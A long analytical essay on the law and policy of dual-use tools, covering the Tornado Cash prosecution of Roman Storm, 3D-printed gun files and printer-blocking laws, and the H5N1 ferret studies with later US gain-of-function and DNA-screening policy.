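The ruling left open whether the people who wrote the program had committed a crime. Prosecutors in New York had charged one of them, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder more than $1 billion, including hundreds of millions for the Lazarus Group, according to Unlock Blockchain. The verdict form of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) listed three counts of conspiracy: to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate sanctions law. In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the unlicensed business count and could not agree on the other two.

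Storm's lawyers said that he wanted to give people privacy and that criminals had misused his work. He never held anybody's money, and after 2020 he couldn't have stopped a thief from using the pools. On this view, publishing a program is very different from running a business that moves money. His supporters also say the case threatens free speech. *This Is Not How The First Amendment Works*, by L33tz, relies on the Bernstein case, even though the opinion in that case was withdrawn.

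Prosecutors focused on the services that Storm and his partners continued to operate for users of the pools. Most people reached the pools through a website that the developers maintained. Withdrawing money costs a fee, and paying it from a known address can reveal the user's identity, so the developers set up a register of middlemen who would pay it for a commission. The indictment alleged that after the Lazarus Group began using the mixer, the developers added a check for sanctioned addresses to the website while privately agreeing that it would be ineffective. Storm was accused of money laundering, and jurors also saw a photograph of him in a T-shirt, perhaps worn as a joke, that showed a washing machine with the Tornado Cash logo.

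The jury convicted Storm on a count that did not require prosecutors to prove he wanted to help criminals. At trial, prosecutors relied on a part of the law that covers a business moving money it knows to be criminal. The case therefore depends largely on whether Storm was running such a business, and a court could find that he was even if he wanted only privacy.

Later in August 2025 a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that "merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime". Prosecutors still asked to retry Storm on the two undecided counts. On 2 April 2026 his lawyers cited the Cox ruling. AMBCrypto's *DOJ rejects Roman Storm defense, says Supreme Court precedent does not apply* calls this a "neutral tool" argument. The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026) reports that prosecutors replied that Cox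 didn't apply and that Storm had taken no meaningful steps to curb illegal use. The company Cox hadn't done much to curb it either, so the better reply is that the ruling concerned copyright liability, and Congress wrote separate rules for moving criminal money.

In August 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla set Storm's retrial for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). She still had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to support a conviction, which both sides had argued before her in April. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, notes that Storm faces up to five years in prison on the count on which he was convicted.

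Other courts have been less hesitant about mixers. In 2024 a Dutch court convicted Storm's fellow developer Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, and he appealed. In September 2026 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reported. But Bitcoin Fog took custody of its customers' coins, so Sterlingov could have refused a customer or shut the service down.

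### Evidence of intent

A court can infer a maker's intent from its marketing, its choice of customers, the features it builds and its decision to keep operating. Marketing is often the best evidence because the maker chose the words and the audience, though a careful maker will avoid incriminating advertisements. The choice of customers is also strong evidence. Phantom vetted its buyers, whereas Cox sold internet connections to anyone who would pay.

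Features are harder to interpret. Remote wiping protects the owner of a stolen phone, and it looked criminal in Phantom's case mainly because the company used it on phones the police had seized. Continuing to operate is even weaker evidence when a business is large and serves the general public, since every internet provider knows that some customers break the law. It is stronger evidence when the maker deals individually with a known criminal, as Phantom did each time it wiped a seized phone.

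### After the maker leaves

Suppose a developer publishes a mixer and permanently gives up control of it the same day. She never chooses to keep serving a known thief, so a court would have to rely on what she said and built before she left. That could be enough, because Souter wrote that distributing a tool meant for infringement can itself be the wrongful act. If she recommended the mixer to thieves when she published it, leaving wouldn't excuse her. But if she said nothing of the kind and the program had obvious lawful uses, a test based on intent would probably clear her, however much stolen money later passed through it.

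A mixer's developer has a good reason to give up control of its code, even though doing so might look suspicious. If she can still change the code, she may be able to steal the deposits, or a criminal or a government may force her to change it. Locking the code protects users from these risks, but she knows when she locks it that nobody will ever be able to exclude a thief from the mixer.

A court applying product liability law would ask whether the developer had a workable alternative, as in New Jersey's case against Glock. One now exists for mixers. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and four colleagues described a mixer whose users can prove that their money didn't come from a list of known thefts, without revealing which deposit was theirs. A version has run on Ethereum since 2025. Whoever keeps the list gains some power to exclude innocent people. It would be unfair to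 blame the Tornado Cash developers for not using this design in 2020, three years before it was published, but anyone who locks a new mixer today has to explain why she didn't use it.

Even a conviction would not remove a locked mixer from the network. But thieves who want dollars still have to exchange their cryptocurrency somewhere. Exchanges have owners, staff and licences, so regulators can require them to refuse suspicious coins even when nobody runs the mixer.

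## 3D-printed guns and the files that make them

People who publish a design file lose control of it at the first download, because every copy works as well as the original. The developers of the coin mixer Tornado Cash, by contrast, gave up control of it through a deliberate procedure. A file that describes a gun is also information, so its publishers can defend it both as speech and as a tool.

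### The Liberator

A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design in thin layers, usually of melted plastic. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by law student Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. *The Liberator (Defense Distributed)*, a curators' note from the Museum of Modern Art in New York, describes the group's goal as a gun that anyone with a 3D printer could make.

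On 8 May, three days after the files' release, the State Department demanded their removal, and Wilson complied. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* explains that officials alleged that sharing the files broke the arms-export rules, which cover technical data about weapons and had once covered encryption programs. Dezeen's *US government blocks downloads of 3D-printed gun* reported that a banner on the group's website now read "the United States government claims control of the information".

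The government could give orders to Wilson, but it could not control the copies other people already had. People had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, and International Business Times said even that figure was probably too low. Copies soon appeared on BitTorrent, according to Digital Trends' *3D-printed gun schematics surface on BitTorrent after takedown order*. Like Grokster's network, BitTorrent had no central server from which officials could delete the files, and officials had no list of the people who had copies.

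But most people who downloaded the Liberator probably had nothing to print it on. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) quotes an industry estimate that there were about 30,000 3D printers in the world in 2012. By 2026 there were more than three million, some of which cost only a few hundred dollars.

### The lawsuits

In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department for censoring speech. A trial judge refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2016, by two votes to one, mainly because foreigners who obtained the files in the meantime would keep them forever, even if the government later won. The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech. CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records that the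 Supreme Court declined to take the case.

The government then reversed its position. In a June 2018 settlement, the State Department agreed to let the company publish and to pay almost $40,000 of the company's costs. A group of states led by Washington sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, blocked the arrangement. He ruled in 2019 that the department had not properly notified Congress or adequately explained its decision.

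The government tried again in 2020 by moving control of most civilian guns, and the files for them, to the Commerce Department. Lasnik blocked the part about files, but an appeals court overturned his order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The Commerce Department still requires a licence to post ready-to-print files for a complete gun online.

None of these rulings settled the speech question, which New Jersey raised more directly. Its attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018. That November, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts, the state made it a crime to distribute code for printing guns to people who are not licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed stopped offering downloads and for some months sent customers the files on USB drives and memory cards. Since 2020 it has published them online again,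 but it screens visitors and refuses people abroad and people in New Jersey without a federal licence. A publisher that screens its customers this way still can't control whom they share the files with.

The company's challenge to the New Jersey law was delayed for years by a dispute over whether it belonged in Texas or New Jersey. In February 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of the suit. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The court refused a rehearing in April, according to Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August, the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and in September it told New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey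 AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*.

### Expressive and functional code

The plaintiffs had argued that all computer code is speech. Krause answered that some code only makes a machine do something, and that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". In her view, an act is not protected just because it could teach somebody something. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she wrote that robbing a bank can teach people how to rob one, but nobody has a right to do it. She also compared code with aeronautical charts, which other courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they convey information.

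Under her test, a court considers the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates. The publisher has to supply these facts. Defense Distributed had listed file types and asserted that every file had artistic and political value, but had not explained which files the law covered or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add this information, but they declined.

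Both sides have described the result in their own favour. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun-control group, goes too far, since Krause said she had no occasion to decide whether the files were protected. In Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs complain that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. That is partly true, but the test itself is a substantial change. Earlier courts had been readier to assume that code was speech and then ask whether the government had a good enough reason to restrict it. In their petition, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) ask the Supreme Court to decide whether "communicative computer code" is covered without the extra showing this test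 requires. Meanwhile, a federal court in Florida has followed Krause's reasoning in a case about California's restrictions.

The test is easy to apply to some files but not to others. A text file about federal gun law is plainly speech, and Krause noted that New Jersey's law doesn't cover it. A file of printer commands is at the other extreme. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explains that such files consist of very simple instructions, such as moving from one point to another while pushing out plastic. The commands for one plain rectangular part ran to 173,490 lines, and hardly anyone would read them to learn what the designer had in mind.

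A design model is a harder case because a single upload lets people both discuss the design and make the part. An engineer can open the file, measure it, criticise it and send back a changed version. Another person can pass the same file to software that turns it into printer commands, and make the part without understanding any of it.

Such a file isn't purely functional, so even under Krause's test its publisher should be able to show that the First Amendment covers it. But the publisher could still lose. In a 2001 case about code for unlocking DVDs, another appeals court accepted that programmers communicate through code, but upheld a ban on posting the DVD code because the law was aimed at what it made a computer do. That approach suits the design model better than a choice between "speech" and "machine", because it lets the state act against the function but requires the state to justify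 the burden on the engineers.

New Jersey's law covers digital models of guns but not printed drawings, articles and arguments about guns. The state could reasonably justify this distinction because making a gun from a paper drawing still takes a machinist's skill, while making one from a digital model may take very little. The similar distinction between books and disks looked arbitrary for encryption, since a reader could type in a printed program. Defense Distributed is correct that its files "do not self-execute", but the remaining human effort may be small.

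### A gun designed for places with strict laws

The FGC-9, a later printed gun, had a more openly stated purpose. JStark, the pseudonymous German designer who released it through an online group in 2020, said he meant it for people in countries where strict laws kept them from having guns. "FGC" abbreviates an obscene dismissal of gun control. The FGC-9 fires repeatedly, unlike the Liberator, which fires one shot and was more effective as a political demonstration than as a weapon. JStark designed the FGC-9 so that Europeans could make it without buying parts that their laws controlled.

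On van de Poel and Kroes's account, stating an object's purpose isn't enough to give it a value. The design must also be able to serve that purpose, as a dike's can and a lethal pacemaker's can't. The FGC-9's design does serve its purpose. It probably meets Miller's test too, because getting round gun laws explains why the design avoids controlled parts much better than anything else does. Someone who can lawfully buy those parts in a shop gains little from avoiding them. The value claim is therefore false of this gun, and would be false even if JStark had never stated the gun's purpose. His statement is useful mainly as evidence of that purpose, which a court or historian would otherwise have to infer from the parts.

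The value need not be bad. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, resistance fighters used FGC-9s against it. In 2023 a Finnish court convicted three far-right men of terrorism offences in a case that involved printed guns of this type. Both groups lived under strict gun laws, so both fit JStark's stated purpose. He chose his users by the law they lived under, regardless of why they wanted a gun. That makes it hard to say he wanted any particular murder, but he could hardly call unlawful possession an unforeseen misuse of his design.

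To win on free speech grounds, Defense Distributed has to show that its files express something, but the more convincingly it does so, the harder it is to describe them as neutral tools.

### How many printed guns the police find

American counts usually combine printed guns with guns assembled from kits. Both are "ghost guns", which have no serial number, so police can't trace them to a sale. Police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes and reported them to federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023. Lieb notes that the US Justice Department report containing these figures didn't give the number of printed guns. Police submit well over 400,000 guns a year for tracing, so privately made guns of all kinds were fewer than one in ten of those submitted.

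California's share has been higher. *AB 2047* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis of a bill on 3D printers, reports that police in the state recovered three ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, when they made up 18.5% of reported crime guns. By 2023, the number had fallen 23%. California had tightened its rules on unfinished parts in 2022, and a federal rule on kits appeared the same year. Gun violence had also risen sharply around 2020 and later eased, so the new rules can't explain the whole decline. But if every kit buyer had switched to a printer, the total should not have fallen so far.

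Some people may have switched since. Everytown reports that recoveries of printed guns rose by about 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, from a little over 30 guns to about 325 in the 20 or so cities that supplied data. The percentage is so large because the starting number was small. Even the later figure is small compared with the number of factory guns that police in large cities recover, though it was rising quickly.

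These counts have other weaknesses. California's "crime guns" include guns that somebody merely possessed illegally. Police have also become better at recognising home-made guns, which pushes the numbers up. One person's hoard can distort a local total. In February 2026, for example, a task force from the Santa Clara County district attorney's office found a San Jose teenager with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns.

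The best-known seizure in the California debate shows how easily printed and factory-made guns are confused. The legislator who introduced the state's printer bill cited 167 guns that Santa Rosa police had seized along with three 3D printers. But 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers, which normally means they once had numbers, so most of the guns probably came from factories.

Individual cases still show who is printing guns. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces Everytown's list of recent arrests, which includes several teenagers and a man on probation for domestic violence. A background check should stop someone like him, but officers found his printer running in a closet, along with two loaded guns and 35 devices for converting guns to automatic fire. In New York, police say the gun used to kill the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in 2024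 was probably printed.

### Kits and unfinished parts

Federal law requires licensed makers and dealers to put serial numbers on guns and to run background checks on buyers. Companies avoided both requirements by selling kits and nearly finished parts, which they said were not yet firearms. In 2022 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) adopted a rule that treats a kit as a firearm if a buyer can readily turn it into one. The rule also covers some unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that hold a gun together.

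The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025, by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people often name man-made things by their intended function, even before they are finished. A novelist may call her draft a novel, and a shopper may call a box of unassembled parts a table. Gorsuch considered one kit before the Court a weapon because its purpose was obvious and it needed so little work to finish.

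This is close to Heyndels's reply to Pitt, that you can't tell what an artefact is from its physical properties alone. But Gorsuch was interpreting a 1968 statute and didn't need to say whether the kit embodied a value. The challengers had also attacked the whole rule, so the government only had to show that it was valid for some products. Kits that need much more work may fall outside the law.

That left room for narrower challenges. In August 2026 a federal judge permanently barred the government from enforcing parts of the rule against Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts* reports that the judge relied on the Fifth Amendment and on a historical tradition of home gunsmithing.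 VanDerStok, by contrast, was about whether the statute authorized the rule.

The ATF rule was never well suited to printed guns. A kit seller has an address and an inventory that inspectors can check, but someone who prints a gun at home buys plastic that is also used for toys and shelf brackets. The rule also doesn't stop a person who may lawfully own a gun from making one.

### Controls built into printers

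Since nobody can recall the files, some legislators have turned to regulating the printers. In 2025 Manhattan's district attorney asked a large printer maker to install gun-detecting software. New York then passed the first law that could make such software compulsory. The governor signed it on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). *Why Proposed “Blocking Technologies” for 3D Printers Are a Terrible Idea* describes a similar proposal in Washington State.

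The software would compare each design with a library of known gun parts and refuse to print close matches. *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, as posted on Public.Law, lets officials build that library from published files and scans of seized guns. A working group must first recommend standards, and if it finds that blocking isn't technically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue any rules.

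The June 2026 draft of California's bill would have banned sales of printers without blocking software starting in December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that legislators dropped both provisions. The final law, approved on 26 September, depends on ASTM International, a private standards body. If ASTM publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible, the state has two years to write its own rules, and a ban on sales begins a year after that (GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026). If no standard has appeared by July 2029, officials can stop looking for one.

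Printer makers and hobbyists doubt that the software works. All3DP's *Lawmakers vs Logic* complains that legislators keep citing a small Spanish company's product, though the site could find only a press release about it. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026) goes too far in repeating the claim that nobody can build such a system. An employee of Physna, which makes shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technique is mature and ready to use on guns. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but searching a library for similar shapes is an ordinary task for a computer. Doing it accurately on every print is much harder.

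A system that blocks only near-exact copies of gun designs will rarely block harmless objects, but a small change to a design may get past it. Looser matching catches more altered designs but also blocks some harmless objects. Rory Mir of EFF gave Lieb the examples of pipes and an S-shaped wall hanger that might resemble a conversion part. Film props and toys are also at risk because they are meant to look like guns.

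Gun parts are presumably a tiny share of what people print, so even a low error rate would produce mostly false alarms. Nobody has published real rates, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is for a gun part, and the software catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. In a million jobs, it would stop 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. For even half of the blocked jobs to be gun parts, the software could wrongly block only about one harmless job in 10,000.

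The objection about privacy depends on where the checking happens. Many printers have too little computing power to reconstruct a shape from their own commands. The manufacturer could send every design to its servers, where it could also look for copyright violations or, under a repressive government, banned symbols. Or it could check designs with software on the customer's computer and make the printer accept jobs only from that software. This is better for privacy, but it ties customers to the manufacturer's program, and a printer could become useless if the company closed. The civil-liberties groups told California's senators that cloud software was the only feasible method. They seem to have overlooked the local method, although EFF itself expects many manufacturers to choose it.

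Supporters reply that the software doesn't have to be perfect. California's June draft called for limits on false alarms and said that the standards could not require software to detect every gun file. Police chiefs argued that stopping a print is better than prosecuting somebody after a shooting. On this view, the system is meant to stop a teenager who downloads a well-known file, even though a skilled gunsmith would get past it.

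That is the right reply to the usual substitution claim, but EFF has an unusually good answer. Everyone who tries to convert a harder-to-convert Glock faces the same difficulty, whereas only one person has to invent a design that evades a printer's software. A teenager can then download the new file as easily as the old one. Officials could add each new design to the library, so the benefit would depend on whether they could keep up. Bill Decker, executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports the New York and California measures even though "it's not going to work".

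California's Senate staff expected ASTM to publish its standard in 2028, in which case the ban on sales might not start until 2031. Until then, shops can keep selling printers without the software, and anyone who owns one can keep using it after the ban starts.

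## Bird flu experiments and the control of dual-use biology

A genetic sequence, like the file for a printed gun, is information that people can copy indefinitely. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons come close to the neutral tool argument, because whether they allow a substance depends mainly on what its owner intends to use it for. Governments still restrict particular microbes, experiments and DNA orders, and most biologists accept at least some of these restrictions.

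### Treaties that judge the purpose

In 1948, a UN commission classed lethal chemical and biological weapons with atomic bombs, according to a United Nations legal history. Unlike bombs, though, microbes and poisons have many peaceful uses. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore bans developing, producing or stockpiling microbes and toxins only when their types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

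The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar rule. It exempts toxic chemicals intended for permitted purposes "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", in the wording reproduced by ASSET, a European project on science and society. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army loads it into a barrel bomb. *Chemical Warfare Agents*, a reference page from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), explains that the criterion covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, so even a newly invented poison is already illegal as a weapon.

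Quantity matters because it is evidence of purpose. A laboratory that tests antidotes needs a little nerve agent, but it would have trouble justifying a tonne. American courts reasoned similarly about the drug company that sold a small-town doctor far too much morphine.

The criterion puts most of the regulation claim into treaty law, since it forbids hostile purposes rather than the substances themselves. It goes further than the claim because it also bans making or keeping a substance for such a purpose. The earlier Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only use in war, and many countries kept stocks in case an enemy broke it. The two conventions also treat munitions designed to spread poison or disease as weapons, whatever purpose their owner claims for them.

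But inspectors can't observe the purpose of biological work. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, partly through institutes that claimed to do civilian research. That convention still has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention does, and EUNPDC, a European network that teaches disarmament, notes that verification needs precise definitions.

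The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of named chemicals, called schedules. Countries must declare any production of these chemicals and admit inspectors, and may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest list, even for research. The treaty also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Governments added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists in 2019, after the poisonings in the English city of Salisbury, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

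National laws rely more heavily on lists. An American laboratory that wants to work with listed microbes and toxins has to register and have its staff vetted, however good its intentions. These rules restrict the tool itself because a harmful use could be discovered too late to stop.

### Two papers about ferrets

By early 2012 the World Health Organization had confirmed about 600 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, and more than half of those patients had died. The true death rate was probably lower, because doctors seldom test people with mild illness. Nearly all the confirmed patients had caught the virus from birds, and nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily from person to person.

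In 2011 two teams made versions of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu and pass it on much as people do. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his results to the journal Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to Nature.

The American government, which had paid for the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee, to review the papers. That December the board advised the journals to publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. It was worried about deliberate misuse. *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reported that the board also feared the details would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely. In January, flu researchers announced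 a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year.

The board reversed itself in March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. Members had concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable dangerous misuse. Many people had also overestimated how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* quotes a statement from Science that the virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air, only animals that researchers had dosed directly with extremely large amounts.

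Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota centre whose news service covered the affair, was one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper. He complained that officials had arranged the meeting to get the result they wanted. The government accepted the board's advice in April, which Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. Fouchier also needed, and got, an export licence from the Dutch government before sending his paper to an American journal, much as the United States had once required licences to export encryption programs. The papers came out in May and June, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*.

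### What each side predicted

Supporters of publication made a kind of substitution claim, arguing that a dangerous strain might evolve naturally whatever the journals did. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes Kawaoka explaining that the viruses then circulating needed very few changes to spread between ferrets. Health officials who knew what to look for could spot such a strain sooner and prepare vaccines. Supporters also feared that countries where H5N1 was common would stop sharing samples if richer countries kept the results to themselves. In February, the WHO had advised publishing the studies in full.

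Opponents of publication could accept what Kawaoka said about the virus and draw the opposite conclusion, because a change that occurs easily in nature may also be easy for a person to make. They doubted that surveillance in poor countries was fast enough to use the findings, and they pointed out that nobody could withdraw the details if the board turned out to be wrong.

The board first proposed a compromise in which scientists and officials with a good reason to see the missing details would receive them privately. But no organisation existed to decide who qualified, and a WHO meeting concluded that nobody could create one quickly, so the choice was effectively between full publication and none.

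More than fourteen years later, nobody has publicly reported an attack or an outbreak that came from the two papers. This is weak evidence of safety, because both sides agreed that the risk in any one year was small. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University estimated that a laboratory doing this kind of work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. They multiplied this by the number of people such a pandemic might kill and got an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that, with the precautions at his own laboratory, an accident would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

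Experience so far can't show which of these estimates is right. If ten laboratories had done such work continuously since 2012, each with the highest risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed, the chance of fourteen years without a resulting pandemic would still have been about 87%. The disagreement is about how often safety equipment and people fail, and whether a laboratory should assume that its own precautions work as designed.

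The predicted benefits are a little easier to check. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiled a list of genetic changes to watch for in H5N1, and scientists looked for such changes after the virus turned up in American dairy cattle in 2024. People have therefore used the findings, but it is harder to show that any government responded sooner because of them.

Lipsitch and Alison Galvani of Yale raised a separate objection in 2014, arguing that researchers could learn much of the same from safer experiments on single viral proteins or on strains that can't spread between people. New Jersey similarly asks whether a workable alternative design existed for Glock's pistols. Defenders of the ferret work answered that studying parts of a virus can't show whether the whole virus will spread. That is true, but it leaves open how valuable it was to know this.

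### American policy since 2004

The board that reviewed the flu papers was created because of the Fink report of 2004, named after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired the committee behind it. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the policing themselves, with local reviewers checking seven kinds of experiment in advance. Government control has grown since then, with several interruptions.

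| Date | Step | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Fink report | Recommended review of seven kinds of experiment, and a national advisory board |
| 2012 and 2014 | Dual-use research policies | Review of federally funded work with 15 named microbes and toxins, if it might have one of seven results |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | Funding pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
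| 2017 | Review framework | Work expected to create or enhance a virus or bacterium that could cause a pandemic |
| 2024 | Combined policy | A longer list of named agents, plus work on possible pandemic pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | Replacement policy | Bans federal funding for such research on any biological agent |

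Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability. The first policy on dual-use research included H5N1 on its list. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* noted that the policy appeared the day before the board announced its reversal on the flu papers. The funding pause of 2014 followed accidents rather than an attack. Federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and flu samples that year, and somebody had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. President Trump signed the executive order that cut short the 2024 policy on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect.

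*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven prohibited outcomes, including making an agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects, weakening immunity to it and bringing back an extinct one. Nearly the same seven outcomes triggered a review under the 2012 policy, but only for research on 15 named agents. The new policy can apply to any agent, and the government will not fund work that falls under one of the seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of research.

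Dropping the list brings the policy closer to the treaties, which also cover agents that nobody has named. But it also moves the policy further from the treaties' general purpose criterion, under which a peaceful purpose makes an experiment lawful. A researcher who wants only to design a vaccine can still lose funding under the 2026 policy because of what the experiment might produce, although officials are supposed to weigh the possible medical benefit. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments would very probably be ineligible for funding.

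An independent body will review projects that only might have one of the seven outcomes. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work, because the policy works through grants, but the government says a working group will look at extending the rules.

Some scientists who had long wanted stricter oversight are unhappy with the wording. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The same article reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's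 *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should spend money on safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect and treat illness. These are good reasons to worry about how officials will apply the policy, but none of the three critics argues that pathogen research should be free of control.

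The suspended projects will stay paused until the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issues its own instructions, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy gives funders 120 days to do this in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the instructions as forthcoming.

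The policy places few restrictions on computer work. Researchers may use federal money to design a new biological agent on a computer, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved, but a proposal to make the agent in a laboratory falls under the rules. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the government chose to set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. New Jersey's law on printed guns applies at an earlier stage, to the design file. In biology, turning a design into a living thing still takes a good deal of skilled work, and one step usually involves a supplier.

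### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories commonly order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it. In 2002 scientists showed that this could be dangerous by building poliovirus from chemically made DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how private organisations responded in the mid-2000s with screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

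Screening software compares each order with sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins. If it finds a close match, the company checks who the customer is and why they want the sequence, and can refuse the order. A supplier can therefore review each request before shipping anything, which a gun-file publisher can't do. Screening is also a compromise between control by list and control by purpose, since the company uses a list to identify orders that need attention and a person then asks about their purpose.

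For years, companies that screened orders for synthetic nucleic acids bore a cost that their competitors could avoid. In April 2024 the White House told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that those rules defined a suspicious sequence mainly by government lists of regulated agents. The executive order of May 2025 required a revision within 90 days, but the revision appeared on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late.

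*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, sets out the new duties. Certified suppliers must use screening software tested by NIST, the government's standards agency. They must also verify their customers, report orders that raise concerns and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will send suppliers trial orders to see whether they catch them. NIH has told its researchers to use certified suppliers for DNA starting 13 July 2027 and for synthesis machines starting 11 October 2027.

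Benchtop DNA synthesizers let a laboratory make DNA without an outside supplier. New ones will have to block any job that approved software hasn't cleared, except for limited offline use. New York and California hope for similar controls on 3D printers, but the controls suit DNA synthesizers better. Far fewer people own synthesizers, the owners are mostly institutions used to inspections, and a scientist whose job is wrongly blocked can explain it to someone.

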